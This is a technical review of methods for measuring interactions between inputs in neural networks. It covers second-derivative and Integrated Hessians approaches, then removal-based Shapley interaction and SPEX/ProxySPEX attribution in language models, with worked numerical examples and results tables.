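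Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that networks with bilinear layers perform competitively, and they found interpretable patterns in the weights of image classifiers and language models. Stacking several bilinear layers makes the interaction between two inputs depend on the input values again, so the simple formula holds only for a single layer. The approach requires choosing the architecture before training, so it cannot explain an existing network of another kind.

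## Second derivatives as a measure of interaction: from ecology to Integrated Hessians

In a bilinear layer, the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs is a constant determined by the weights. In an ordinary network, it also depends on where the inputs place each hidden unit on its activation curve, so it varies between observations. It still has an advantage over the summaries of first derivatives, because it is zero everywhere for two inputs that do not interact, however curved their separate effects are, and it identifies the pair when it is not zero.

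### The formula for one hidden layer

The generalised weight of input i is the sum of vⱼσ′(zⱼ)wᵢⱼ over the hidden units. When another input k rises by a tiny amount, the sum zⱼ going into unit j rises by wₖⱼ times that amount, and the slope σ′(zⱼ) changes at the rate σ″(zⱼ). The generalised weight of input i therefore changes with input k at the rate

Mᵢₖ = Σⱼ vⱼ σ″(zⱼ) wᵢⱼ wₖⱼ

This is the mixed second derivative of the log-odds. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) gives the same product of σ″ and two weights for a single layer inside a deep network. For the logistic curve, σ″ equals h(1 − h)(1 − 2h), where h is the unit's output. It is zero at the midpoint of the curve, peaks in size at about 0.096 on either side, and approaches zero as the unit saturates. Setting k equal to i gives the curvature with respect to input i. The table of all these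 values is called the Hessian, with the curvatures on its diagonal and the interactions everywhere else.

Integrating M over a rectangle, with input i running from a to b and input k from a′ to b′, gives the interaction contrast in log-odds. Integrating over input k undoes one of the two derivatives and leaves the generalised weight of input i when input k is b′, minus its value when input k is a′. Integrating this difference over input i undoes the other derivative and leaves the contrast. The contrast therefore equals the average of M over the rectangle multiplied by the rectangle's area.

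On the probability scale, the second derivative has an additional term:

∂²p/∂xᵢ∂xₖ = p(1 − p) × [Mᵢₖ + (1 − 2p)w̃ᵢw̃ₖ]

Here w̃ᵢ and w̃ₖ are the generalised weights. The second term is the interaction that comes only from converting log-odds into probabilities, as in the genetic network without hidden units. An analyst who differentiates the probability gets the sum of the two terms and cannot separate them without also calculating M.

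### Pairs of inputs in ecology

In 2006 Gevrey and colleagues took the partial derivatives method from their earlier comparison and extended it to pairs of inputs. They used second derivatives with respect to two inputs, so an ecologist could examine how two environmental variables act together.

The mixed second derivative removes the ambiguity in the NeuralSens rules because it distinguishes the product x₁x₂ from half the sum of squares, although the first derivatives of these two functions have the same distribution. The drawback is a larger number of results. With ten inputs, each observation has ten first-order sensitivities but 45 mixed second derivatives, one for each pair of inputs. Olden's objection to field data also applies to pairs.

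### The infertility network at different points

Only hidden unit 1 of the infertility network responds to the inputs, so M has a single term. For induced and spontaneous abortions it is −5.141 × (−2.200) × (−3.369) × σ″(z₁), or about −38.1 × σ″(z₁). The unrounded weights give these values:

| Induced | Spontaneous | M at age 22, parity 1 | M at age 32, parity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
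| 1 | 0 | 2.15 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.65 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1 | −3.09 | −0.97 |
| Interaction contrast | | 2.21 | 2.03 |

The sign changes in the fourth row because two abortions push the hidden unit past the midpoint of its curve. Past that point, a further small increase in one kind of abortion would weaken the effect of the other. Yet the contrast between having none and having one of each is clearly positive in both columns. An analyst who calculated M only for a woman of 32 with one abortion of each kind would conclude that the two offset each other.

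The error can also go the other way. For a woman of 42 with a parity of 1 and one induced abortion, M is +1.04, but the contrast at that age is −0.64. Averaging the derivative over the four corners does not solve the problem either. At age 22 the average is 0.76, about a third of the contrast, because the derivative is much larger in the middle of the square than at most of its corners. A second derivative is as local as a first derivative, and for counts such as parity and induced abortions it describes changes smaller than one, which cannot occur.

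### Networks made of flat pieces

Many modern networks use rectified linear units. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Second derivatives are zero on each piece and do not exist at the creases.

The unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the logical "and" from the previous case, has an interaction contrast of 1. Its sensitivity to x₁ is 0 on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 1 on the other. The interaction comes entirely from this jump, which occurs on a line with no area, so integrating the second derivative over the flat pieces on either side gives 0 instead of 1. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that averaging over more observations does not help, because the average of zeros is zero.

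The interaction is real even without a product term. *Interactions and computer experiments* treats piecewise definitions as a separate source of interactions. A change of scale can sometimes remove an interaction that comes from a product, as when taking logarithms turns x₁x₂ into a sum, but interactions that come from a piecewise definition always remain.

The usual repair is to replace each rectified unit with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus after training, while keeping the weights:

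SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz))/β

A larger β gives a sharper bend. With β = 10, the mixed second derivative in the example is 2.5 on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, but only 0.0005 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smoothed network also differs slightly from the original. Its interaction contrast is 0.86 because two of the corners lie on the bend, where SoftPlus raises the output.

Torop and colleagues object that smoothing every unit inside a deep network has uneven effects on the output. They smooth the output itself, by averaging it over random nudges to the inputs. If the nudges δ are independent with standard deviation s, the mixed second derivative of the smoothed output is

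E[δ₁ × ∂f/∂x₂(x + δ)]/s²

where E denotes the average over nudges. The formula needs only first derivatives of the original network. It measures whether the sensitivity to x₂ tends to be higher when the nudge to x₁ is positive. In the example, nudges with a standard deviation of 0.5 give 0.56 on the bend and 0.21 at (1, 1), so the interaction is visible from the corner.

They tested both repairs on a network that had memorised a function with a different mixed derivative in each quadrant: 5, 3, 12 and −10. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, a balanced estimate would be the average, 2.5. Their own estimate stayed close to 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of smoothing, while SoftPlus reached it only in a narrow range of β. The analyst still has to choose the amount of smoothing, which determines how far from the observation an interaction can be and still count.

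### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues deal with the choice of point by averaging along a path, as integrated gradients do for single inputs. An input's integrated gradient is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply integrated gradients to it a second time. The result shows how much input j contributed to the importance of input i. For two different inputs it is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

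where x′ is the baseline and α and β are now fractions of the path. When i and j are the same, the formula has an extra term with the first derivative, and Janizek and colleagues interpret the result as the input's main effect.

They prove several properties that they consider necessary for a sensible interaction score:

- All the scores, including the main effects, add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- An input that interacts with no other has a main effect equal to its integrated gradient.
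- Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ.
- The scores of a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Two networks with the same outputs have the same scores, which is not true of Neural Interaction Detection.

Exclusive-or shows the benefit of integrating along a path from the baseline. Their network was saturated at all four data points, so the ordinary Hessian was zero at each of them. Integrated Hessians also gave zeros at the baseline, (0, 0). At (1, 1), integrated gradients are zero for both inputs, but Integrated Hessians gave each input a main effect of 5.48 and each of the two interaction entries a value of −5.48. The interaction cancels the increase that each input would produce on its own.

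The method also separates the three functions that had identical integrated gradients at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0):

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of each input | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Interaction, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ | −0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction contrast | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first column gives the limit as the smoothing becomes very slight. The signs are correct in every column, but the sizes are too small. The product has no effect until both inputs change, yet half of its output appears as main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that a method should assign a pure interaction entirely to the inputs that take part in it. They first split a function into such pure parts. With two inputs, the pure interaction equals the contrast with the baseline.

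*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another score, the Shapley–Taylor index, as a sampling-based approximation to Integrated Hessians. The two differ for the product even without sampling error, because the Shapley–Taylor index gives the pair a score of 1 and each input alone a score of 0.

For the 32-year-old woman in the integrated gradients example, Integrated Hessians assigns 0.87 to the interaction in the infertility network, less than half of the contrast. The main effects are 0.67 for the induced abortion and 1.26 for the spontaneous one, although each abortion alone would add only about 0.2 and 0.6, respectively. A reader who took "main effect" to mean the effect of one abortion alone would overestimate both effects.

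The scores also depend on the baseline. If either input of a pair equals its baseline value, the pair's score is zero, however strongly the two interact. Janizek and colleagues therefore offer a version that averages over many baselines from the training data. This avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but the score no longer compares the input with a particular alternative, such as the same woman without abortions.

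### Tests of Integrated Hessians

In their most direct test, Janizek and colleagues simulated five independent inputs and made the outcome a sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients from 10 down to 1 in size and alternating signs. They trained a network on these data and ranked the pairs for each observation. The table gives the rank correlations with the true interactions, and with those in a second dataset that used maximum and minimum functions instead of products:

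| | Products, whole dataset | Products, each observation | Max/min, whole dataset | Max/min, each observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the observation | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | | 0.878 | |

The ordinary Hessian probably scored only 0.008 because it doesn't measure an interaction's contribution to the outcome. For a term such as 10x₁x₂, the second derivative is 10 for every observation, while the contribution is 10 times the product of the inputs and is as often negative as positive. The Hessian correctly gives the rate at which one input's effect changes with the other, and it still ranked the pairs perfectly over the whole dataset. A more serious limitation is that even the best methods explained individual predictions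 poorly when the interactions were not products, as the low values in the last column show.

A second test used ten inputs and 20 interacting pairs. The researchers ranked the interactions with each method, replaced the highest-ranked ones in the outcome with noise, and retrained the network to see how quickly its error rose. They altered the outcome because deleting the inputs would also have removed their separate effects. Error rose faster with the Integrated Hessians ranking than with any other except one based on an estimate of the Shapley Interaction Index, which did equally well. That index took far longer to compute, and would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 observations with 500 inputs.

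Integrated Hessians is slower than some alternatives when there are few inputs, because it calculates second derivatives at many points on the path, usually fewer than 300 and often about 50. Janizek and colleagues prove for a single SoftPlus unit that a smoother bend requires fewer points. Lowering β therefore saves time, but the function being explained is then further from the original network.

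They also applied the method to 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax had the largest attribution, but this attribution varied between samples. Part of the variation came from a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, which separate data supported (p = 0.0002). The interaction was more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes, so it depended on other inputs. Plotting the pair's interaction score against gene activity revealed this dependence, which an average over patients would have hidden.

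### Fitting a second network to the first derivatives

Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, in *Second Glance* (2024), avoid both smoothing and baselines. They train an ordinary network with rectified units, calculate its sensitivities at every observation, and train a second network to predict those sensitivities from the inputs. The second network's derivatives estimate the first network's second derivatives. The extra computation is mainly in training the second network.

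They tried this on two public datasets with five inputs each, one on whether bank customers accept an offer and one on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The second network explained 91 and 83 percent of the variance in the sensitivities. But a good fit to a function does not guarantee a good fit to its derivatives. Here the function has jumps, and the second network replaces each jump with a slope that depends on that network's design. The method also does not ensure that the two estimates for a pair agree, although a mixed second derivative is the same in either order. Shahid and colleagues leave checking this symmetry to future work.

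Their validation does not support the method. They compared the signs of their estimates with the signs of SHAP interaction scores from a separate decision-tree model. The signs agreed in 45.4 percent of cases for the bank data and 50.4 percent for the income data. Shahid and colleagues consider this much agreement very unlikely to occur by chance, but two random sets of signs agree about half the time. The result doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong either, because the two models may have learned different interactions.

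### Averaging over the data and measuring uncertainty

Scientists often want to know whether two variables interact at all, not how they interact for one patient. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2020) therefore combines the second derivatives from all the observations into an interaction score. It uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Drawing weights repeatedly gives many slightly different networks, and the spread of the interaction score across them shows how uncertain the score is.

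Averaging the signed values can cancel a real interaction. One term in their simulations was x₂² × exp(x₃), with x₂ evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5. Its mixed second derivative, 2x₂ × exp(x₃), is negative for half the observations and positive for the other half, and averages to zero. Taking absolute values first prevents this, as does squaring, which Friedman and Popescu use in their definition. Roustant discusses that definition alongside the squared first derivatives that engineers use in *DGSM for interactions*. But absolute values and squares also stop random errors from cancelling, so a trained network will appear to have a small interaction between almost every pair of inputs.

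The compromise of Cui and colleagues is to divide the observations into groups of similar cases, average the signed values within each group, and then average the absolute values of the group results. With one group this is the absolute value of the signed average, and with one observation per group it is the average absolute value. To compare the three, they shuffled the outcomes in real datasets 500 times, so that every interaction they detected was false. With 95 percent intervals, about 5 percent of pairs should have appeared significant:

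| | Signed average | Groups | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bicycle rentals | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

An average of absolute values is almost always positive, so an interval around it easily excludes zero, which helps explain the 100 percent. The grouped version is close to 5 percent for two datasets and nearly twice that for house prices. On the original bicycle data, the grouped version's top pair was the hour and whether it was a working day, which makes sense because commuters rent at different times from weekend riders. The signed average could not detect this pair.

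Cui and colleagues also prove that a network with a smaller prediction error has a smaller upper bound on the error in its interaction scores. The integral identity makes this plausible for averages over a region. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, no interaction contrast is wrong by more than 4ε, and the average second derivative over a rectangle is the contrast divided by the area. This bound does not apply at single points, where tiny ripples in a network's output can greatly change its second derivatives, just as they can change its sensitivities. Averages over groups of observations are therefore more trustworthy than the value for one observation, provided the groups are not too small.

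### Three-way interactions

A second derivative involves only two inputs, so it can miss an interaction among three. The mixed second derivative of x₁x₂x₃ with respect to the first two inputs is x₃, which is zero wherever x₃ is zero. At the origin all three pairs have a value of zero. For three-input exclusive-or, written as a formula that is linear in each input, the derivative is 4x₃ − 2, so it is −2 when x₃ is 0 and 2 when x₃ is 1. Different ways of using these derivatives give very different scores to the same pair:

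| Score for x₁ and x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | Three-input exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivative at (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| Second derivative at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Signed average over the eight cases | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians at (1, 1, 1), Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ | 0.22 | −0.11 |

The average absolute value does show that the inputs of exclusive-or interact. But it gives all three pairs a score of 2, the same score it gives them for 2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions.

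Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, apply integrated gradients three times to score triples of inputs. They simulated 500 observations of eight inputs, with an outcome that included 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₆x₇x₈, and recovered both triples. Their model was a Gaussian process, which is smooth, so the test avoided the problem of rectified units. Repeating the operation also divides the credit among more scores. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the scores that involve all three inputs add up to only 2/9 of the output. The rest goes to pairs and single inputs, although changing only one or two inputs from the baseline would have no effect.

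*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calculates the Shapley interaction index from second derivatives of a different function, which interpolates between the network's predictions with each input at its baseline or actual value. The function has one variable per input, running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value. Integrating the mixed second derivative for a pair of inputs as all the variables rise together from 0 to 1 gives that pair's index. Because the function is linear in each variable, the network needs no smoothing, and with two inputs the index is exactly the interaction contrast. But for three-input exclusive-or from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the mixed derivative for every pair is 4t − 2 when all the variables equal t. The negative first half of the integral cancels the positive second half, so every pair scores zero.

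### Recent uses of the full table of second derivatives

*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) gives each input four numbers: the average absolute sensitivity, the variance of the sensitivity, the average absolute curvature, and the sum of the average absolute mixed derivatives with all other inputs. The first two resemble the NeuralSens measures, and the last two separate curvature from interaction, which the NeuralSens measures do not do. The fourth number does not show which inputs the given input interacts with, but the researchers also plot the scores of all the pairs.

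They tracked these numbers during training on simulated loan data with a built-in interaction between two inputs. The sensitivity to an input with a simple effect rose first. The interaction scores stayed low for about 60 rounds of training, then rose sharply as the predictions improved, and the final network explained 99 percent of the variance. A network too small for the task explained only 25 percent, and its scores did not match the design of the data. Low interaction scores can therefore result from ending training too early or using too small a network, even when the inputs interact in the data.

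The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. An image with 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs, so calculating a second derivative for each pair at every point of a path is impractical. *H-Sets* reduces the work by starting from one pixel in each region of an image and calculating only that pixel's second derivatives with the others. It groups the starting pixel with the pixels that have the largest values, then scores the whole group with first derivatives along a path. *H-Sets* reports that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns, and uses a different smooth approximation instead. It does not use second derivatives for the final scores, because saturation can make them vanish even where the interaction is strong.

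The shortcut can also miss interactions. It normally starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradient, but for exclusive-or at (1, 1), both inputs have an integrated gradient of zero. The published rule also keeps only second derivatives above a positive threshold. It could group the two wheels of a bicycle if the network needs both, but it would miss a cat's face and tail if either one is enough, because the second derivative between them would be negative.

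## What word-by-word scores miss in language models

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can take derivatives with respect to those numbers, but words themselves can't change by small amounts. Researchers therefore often hide words or passages and run the model again. Each word is then either present or absent, and researchers can ask how much of the model's behaviour a sum of single-word scores reproduces.

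### The removal test

The test explains a model's response to one text. The analyst divides the text into units, such as words or sentences, then hides a random subset of them and records the output, usually repeating this thousands of times. The output has to be a single number, such as a film-review classifier's score for "positive" before it is converted into a probability, or the log-probability of the answer that a model generated from the full text.

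The analyst then fits an additive model, with one coefficient per unit, and a second model that adds terms for groups of units. Both predict the output for new random subsets. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variance explained, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average output.

This test avoids the confusion between curvature and interaction that affects summaries of sensitivities, because a unit that is only present or absent has no curvature. If the same subset always produces the same output, any variance the best additive model cannot explain comes from interactions.

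Take the sentence "The film was not bad", with invented outputs for the four ways of hiding "not" and "bad":

| Words present | Output | Best additive model | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| "not" only | −1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| "bad" only | −3 | −1.75 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | −0.25 | 1 |

The interaction contrast is 1 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 5. The best additive model gives "not" a coefficient of 1.5 and "bad" a coefficient of −0.5. It explains 29 percent of the variance and wrongly predicts a negative score for the full sentence. Adding an interaction term for the two words would make every prediction exact.

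*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods assign positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although hiding "never" turns the model's prediction negative.

### Shapley values and interaction indices

The last column of the table gives each word's Shapley value, as in SHAP. This is the average change in the output when the word is added, across every order of adding the words. Adding "not" first changes the output by −1, and adding it after "bad" changes it by 4, so its value is 1.5. The value of "bad" is −0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output with both words hidden.

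Here the Shapley values equal the coefficients of the best additive model, but they are added to the output with both words hidden. The resulting sums are exact in the first and last rows and wrong by 2.5 in the other two, which gives an R² of −0.43. Shapley values are designed to divide up the full output, not to predict the output when some words are hidden.

With more words, the two kinds of score usually differ. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) defines both as averages of a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Banzhaf values are also the coefficients of the best additive model when each word has an even chance of being hidden.

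A Shapley interaction index applies the same averaging to the interaction contrast. For words i and k, it averages

f(T, i, k) − f(T, i) − f(T, k) + f(T)

over every subset T of the other words, again with equal total weight for each size of subset. Here f is the output when only the listed words are present. In the example there are no other words to hide, so the index is 5. For groups of three or more, the contrast has more terms with alternating signs.

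Calculating the indices exactly requires the output for every subset of words. Twenty words have about a million subsets, and 100 words have about 10³⁰. Estimating the indices from a sample of subsets avoids the need for every output, but the number of groups is still a problem. A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and one of 1,000 words has more than 8 trillion groups of exactly five. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for interactions handled only about 20 inputs.

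### SPEX

SPEX avoids listing the groups by assuming that only a few matter and that these are small. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group. Each term adds a fixed amount, called a Fourier coefficient, when an even number of the group's members are hidden and subtracts it when the number is odd. For "not bad", the pair's coefficient is 1.25, which equals the error of the best additive model in every row.

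To find the large terms, SPEX hides units in planned patterns that sort all the terms randomly into 256 bins and reveal only each bin's total. If large terms are rare, many of them will be the only large term in their bin. SPEX then repeats the measurements after switching a chosen set of units between hidden and visible. The switch reverses a term's sign if the set contains an odd number of the units in that term's group, so after enough switches the signs identify the group.

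Small terms in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs. SPEX therefore chooses the switches using an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy channels. It distributes the terms among bins in three ways. When it finds a term, it subtracts it from the other bins that contain it, which may reveal more terms.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They also used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that generates text, on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 new random subsets per text:

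| Task and length | Additive model | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | | 0.63 |

Across all lengths, the additive model explained 59 to 84 percent of the variance for reviews, but only 29 to 53 percent for the questions. Shapley values did much worse, with an R² of −17.31 for the longest reviews. The gap between SPEX and the additive model is smaller for long texts, but interactions may matter just as much there. SPEX left 29 percent of the variance unexplained in the longest reviews and 52 percent in the DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, probably because many interactions were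 too small or too numerous to find.

These results took between 16,128 and 43,008 model calls per text, depending on its length. For the shortest reviews, the analyst could have measured every subset of words with fewer calls than SPEX uses. A text of 14 words has 16,384 subsets, and SPEX makes 21,504 calls for it.

The interactions sometimes matched human judgement. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

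Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. 92.1 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini still wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

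### ProxySPEX

Calling a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of calls by assuming that important interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of words matters, so do smaller groups within it. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest interaction terms and removed one member from each. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups also had terms among the largest.

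This pattern comes partly from how the method writes interactions. If a model responds only when three words are all present, its output has equally large terms for the three words together, for each pair and for each word alone. Three-input exclusive-or, by contrast, has only a constant and a term for all three inputs together.

ProxySPEX hides random subsets of units and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the ones before it. Units on the same path through a tree can interact, and an exact formula converts the trees into the kind of terms SPEX uses. About 200 terms kept nearly all of the accuracy.

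Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384 calls to the model for a text of 256 words. On reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs about 15 to 25 percent more faithfully than the lasso, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero. With the same limited number of calls, SPEX was often no better than the lasso, so an interaction method can lose its advantage over single-word scores when it has too little data.

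The units can be parts of the model instead of words. Butler and colleagues also switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. On new history questions, the model answered more accurately with the heads chosen using ProxySPEX than with those chosen using the lasso, so the interactions between heads contained useful information.

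The evidence for the hierarchy is narrower than the method's intended use. The two tasks in the 20-sample check used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text. Neither model generates answers. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that boosted trees performed poorly in simulations where groups of five inputs mattered but their smaller subgroups did not.

### Evidence from 2026

Thies and colleagues dispute the accuracy of ProxySPEX, but not the importance of interactions. They object that its conversion is so slow for deep trees that it has to discard terms, and that the result describes the trees rather than the language model. Their alternative, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction indices directly from the trees and, where useful, estimates a correction from the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by a large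 factor. The correction becomes noisy for large groups and long inputs, so they recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs.

Other work supports the assumption that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduced language models' outputs on all masked versions of an input with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a model built from interactions can match the output for every subset of the input. The proof alone is weak evidence of sparsity, because a model with one adjustable term for each subset can always fit every output, so the 3 to 5 percent result is the stronger support.

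### Gradient scores compared with removals

Removing words also tests derivatives. A smooth function that fits the invented "not bad" outputs is −n − 3b + 5nb, where n and b are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is hidden. At the full sentence, the derivatives are 4 for "not" and 2 for "bad". These match the drops in output from hiding either word alone. Their sum predicts a drop of 6 when both words are hidden, but the output drops by only 1.

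In a real model, the effect of hiding even one word can be hard to predict from derivatives, because they describe only small changes to the word's embedding and hiding the word is a large one. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives to the score. Without them, its scores matched the passages containing the answer less well.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared gradients with removals in three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each token by the total size of the derivatives with respect to its embedding. They then measured how far the probability of the model's response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals.

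Gradients did consistently worse than a method that learns how much weight to give each attention head. That method roughly matched additive models fitted by removing parts of the text in question many times. All of these methods add up single-unit scores, so gradients did worse because they estimated the separate effects less accurately, not because they missed interactions.

Additive scores are often good enough for finding the sources of an answer. *ContextCite* (2024) found that a few sentences often explain a generated statement, and that additive models are often quite faithful. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This is compatible with the modest R² values for HotpotQA, because an additive model that explains 53 percent of the variance has a correlation of 0.73 with the outputs. That may be enough to identify the main sources, but not to predict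 what happens when several are missing.

Gradients also do well when a few explicit words determine the result. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, which greatly reduced a model's accuracy on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Integrated gradients identified openly toxic words but tended to miss words that mattered only in context.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested integrated gradients inside two language models. They trained a small module that changes the model's internal values at each token to imitate the effect of adding a suggestion to the prompt or removing one. They cancelled individual changes and compared the effects with the integrated-gradients scores. The median rank correlations were 0.58 and 0.68, against 0.36 and 0.53 for the size of the change alone. Each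 correlation used ten positions, five of them chosen for their large scores. The test cancelled only one change at a time, so it could not reveal interactions.

The quality of the scores also depends on which output is differentiated. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) takes derivatives of quantities that reflect the model's whole distribution over possible next words, or its confidence, instead of the score of one word. In token-removal tests on six models and two datasets, these variants outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. A better choice of output can therefore improve word-by-word scores, but each word still gets only one number.

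### Objections to removing words

Hiding words produces text that people would not write. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that hiding words is a valid test only if the model was trained on text with similar gaps. Models that generate text one token at a time usually were not, so an apparent interaction may partly reflect how the model responds to damaged text.

Random subsets make this problem worse. If each of 100 words has an even chance of being hidden, nearly every subset is missing 35 to 65 words. The R² values for SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore mostly measure fit on texts with about half their words hidden, and may be a poor guide to the effect of hiding just one or two. Sampling more subsets with only a few words hidden would measure that effect better, but could miss interactions among large groups.

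The result also depends on what replaces a missing word. Kang and colleagues used an unknown-word placeholder, Cohen-Wang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the hidden tokens, and *DMDIntel* used blank spaces. Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while a placeholder leaves a visible gap. These choices compare the original with different alternatives and can give different contrasts, so an interaction is more convincing if it appears with several of them.

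*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the scale and density of a method's scores can affect the results of removal tests, which makes methods harder to compare. A method might appear better because of how it spreads its scores over the text, even if it doesn't rank the words more accurately. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) object that researchers often validate interpretation methods on only a handful of examples, and they ask for tests on at least dozens of varied tasks. They count SPEX, which Yu helped to develop, among the methods that struggle to meet some of their standards.

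Finally, long lists of interactions are hard to read, and SPEX needed about 80 terms on average for the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both say that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores.

Even a short list needs a clear definition of each number, including the main effects in Integrated Hessians. A reader who sees only "not: 1.5, interaction: 5" might not realise that "not" on its own lowers the output by 1.
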